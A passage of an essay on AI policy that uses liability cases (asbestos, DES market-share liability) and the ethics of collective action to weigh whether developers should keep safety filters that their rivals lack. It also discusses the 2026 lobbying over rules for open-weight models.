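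A working radio was cheap, available and clearly useful. The closest parallel in AI is probably a safeguard that some developers already use, such as a classifier for requests about biological weapons. A company without one could not excuse itself by pointing out that most of its competitors also lack one. The case gives much less support for blaming a developer that lacks a safeguard nobody yet knows how to build.

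A developer could also argue that it did not cause the harm. Someone who sues for an injury normally has to show that it would not have happened *but for* the defendant's carelessness. If the attacker would otherwise have used another model, the victim cannot show that.

Williams and colleagues warn developers not to rely too much on this. They imagine a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. He would have been safe only if at least four of the mines had protected him, so each company can say that its own precautions would have made no difference. They write that courts in some places would still hold each company liable. Parfit's smallest group is hard to identify here, since any four of the five mines would qualify. He noticed the same difficulty in a case where five people do a job that needs only four.

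Real asbestos cases often raise a slightly different problem because nobody can tell whose asbestos did the damage. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers, and Britain's highest court let the workers recover damages from any employer that had materially increased their risk. The court made this exception partly because the ordinary rule would have let every careless employer escape liability by blaming the others.

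Williams and colleagues see another danger for a developer that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because a rival has none. Adopting the safeguard shows that the developer knew about the risk, so it can hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's framework requires the company to announce any such change publicly, which is good for openness but could also give a victim's lawyer useful evidence. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer never to acknowledge the risk.

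When nobody can identify whose product caused an injury, a court may divide the damages among the manufacturers. Between 1941 and 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but the cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear. By then, few families could find out which of about 200 companies had made their pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a daughter who could not identify the manufacturer.

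In a simpler case in 1948, the court had held two hunters liable after both fired carelessly towards a third man, although only one could have hit him in the eye and nobody knew which. The hunter who hit him was certainly in court. But the daughter's appeal involved only five companies, and perhaps none had made her mother's pills. The court therefore required her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would then pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

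If 100 daughters suffer the same injury and one company sold 30% of the pills, that company probably injured about 30 of the daughters. If it pays 30% of the damages in each of the 100 cases, it will pay some women it never harmed, but its total payment will be about the same as if it had compensated those 30 in full.

This rule would suit AI less well, because every company made DES to the same formula, while AI models and their safeguards differ. If two chatbots had the same number of users but one caused three times as many injuries, charging each developer half the damages would be unfair to the more careful developer and give the other less reason to improve. The rule would also often be unnecessary, since a closed model's records may show who asked what. It might be most useful when an attacker ran one of several similar open-weight models on a private computer and left no record. Even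 then, the victim would have to prove that the developers were at fault, and a court might decide that the attacker, rather than any developer, was the real cause.

The daughter also accused the companies of acting together, partly because they had relied on one another's tests. The court rejected this because she had not alleged a common plan to test badly or to leave out warnings. Similarly, a developer that copies a rival's weak safeguards is not necessarily conspiring with it, though an agreement between them to weaken safeguards could be a conspiracy. Courts have largely not tested how any of these doctrines apply to equally risky AI models.

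### Fairness to a company that has to go first

Suppose a government requires one developer to screen questions about viruses but doesn't require the same of an equally capable rival. The first developer pays for the filter, annoys some honest users and loses customers to the rival. It has a reasonable complaint, but it is easy to get the remedy wrong.

Glover discusses eight men who offer to push a car uphill when six would be enough. If one stops pushing, he makes the work harder for the rest. But someone who stays at home when his party is certain to win doesn't make voting harder for others, so Glover sees little substance in a complaint about that. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, points out that people who care about fairness may still think it wrong to leave the work to others, even if this burdens nobody.

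By either standard the first developer has a point, because the rival leaves it to do the work of preventing harm and also takes its customers. But the complaint is that the rival isn't doing its share, and it would be odd to solve that by letting the first developer stop too. If the government lifts the rule, the two companies are equal again, but the people the filter protected lose some protection, even though they had no part in the unfairness. Extending the rule to the rival also makes the companies equal, and it protects those people better.

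Lifting the rule can still be right. A filter that blocks far more useful work than harm should be removed, whether or not the rival has one. There may also be a good reason to start with one company, such as a much larger number of users. American courts generally let legislatures deal with a problem one step at a time, and a developer has less reason to complain if its rivals come under the rule six months later than if it is still the only one covered after five years.

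### When the rule cannot reach the rival

Governments can't always extend a rule to foreign developers or to weights already released, but they may be able to reach such rivals indirectly. The Hindustan Times reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. For Chinese developers, whom American law does not reach, he wanted the United States to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to stop large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

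These measures would reach foreign rivals only partly. Z.AI says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, so a ban on American chips might have slowed it less than Amodei hoped.

If the rule really can't be extended to rivals, applying it only to the developer isn't favouritism. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers doesn't wrong the one he saves by making her wear a life jacket that the other won't get. If the rule still does enough good, the developer's complaint about carrying the burden alone doesn't outweigh the interests of the people the developer might otherwise harm. But if nearly all the blocked users move to an equally dangerous foreign model, the developer deserves relief because the rule has stopped working.

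The dissenting judge in the DES case raised a similar problem. He warned that the burden would fall unevenly on companies that people could sue in California, which might end up paying for everyone else. California's courts later confirmed that each company owes only its own share. That seems fair to the companies, but it left injured women to bear the shares of companies they could not sue. A government faces much the same choice when it decides whether to exempt a domestic AI developer because a foreign one is out of reach. It could reduce the unfairness without an exemption, for instance by helping to pay for tests or by setting a date to review whether users have moved abroad.

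### Who gains from the comparison

Companies that sell access to closed models gain if governments restrict open-weight rivals, which are often cheaper. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies China's approach to AI at King's College London, finds it suspicious that these companies called for slower development while Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also think the companies' fears about safety are at least partly sincere.

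A rule can also favour large companies without mentioning open-weight models. A mandatory test that costs $5 million will take 0.01% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% from one with $50 million. The rule would apply equally to both and still drive the smaller one out of the market.

Other companies gain from an exemption. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open-weight models from any developer, and in July 2026 its chief executive shared a letter urging policymakers not to impose premature restrictions. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI joined later. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied that he was protecting his business and wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weight models".

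Commercial interests do not fully explain who took which side. Google and OpenAI earn much of their AI income from closed models, but they signed. In September OpenAI called for binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful systems, and The Standard reports that OpenAI did not want those rules to restrict open models. Critics close to the White House still accused the leading companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance.

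A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, but the claim may still be true. Anthropic gains if people worry about open-weight models, but people with no competing product have confirmed that users can strip the safeguards from those models. Open-weight models also help small companies and researchers, even though Nvidia has an interest in easing worries about them. Dismissing every interested party would leave few people who know how the models work. Government testers have interests too, since an American agency that tests Chinese models may feel pressure to find that those models are behind.

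A more useful test of a company's argument is what the company itself would have to accept if people took the argument seriously. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would bind Anthropic as well as its open-weight rivals, which counts somewhat in its favour, although Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than most. A developer deserves more suspicion if it calls a rival's model too dangerous to publish but cites the same model as a reason to weaken its own filters. If the rival's model is that dangerous, the developer's weaker filters could make the problem worse.
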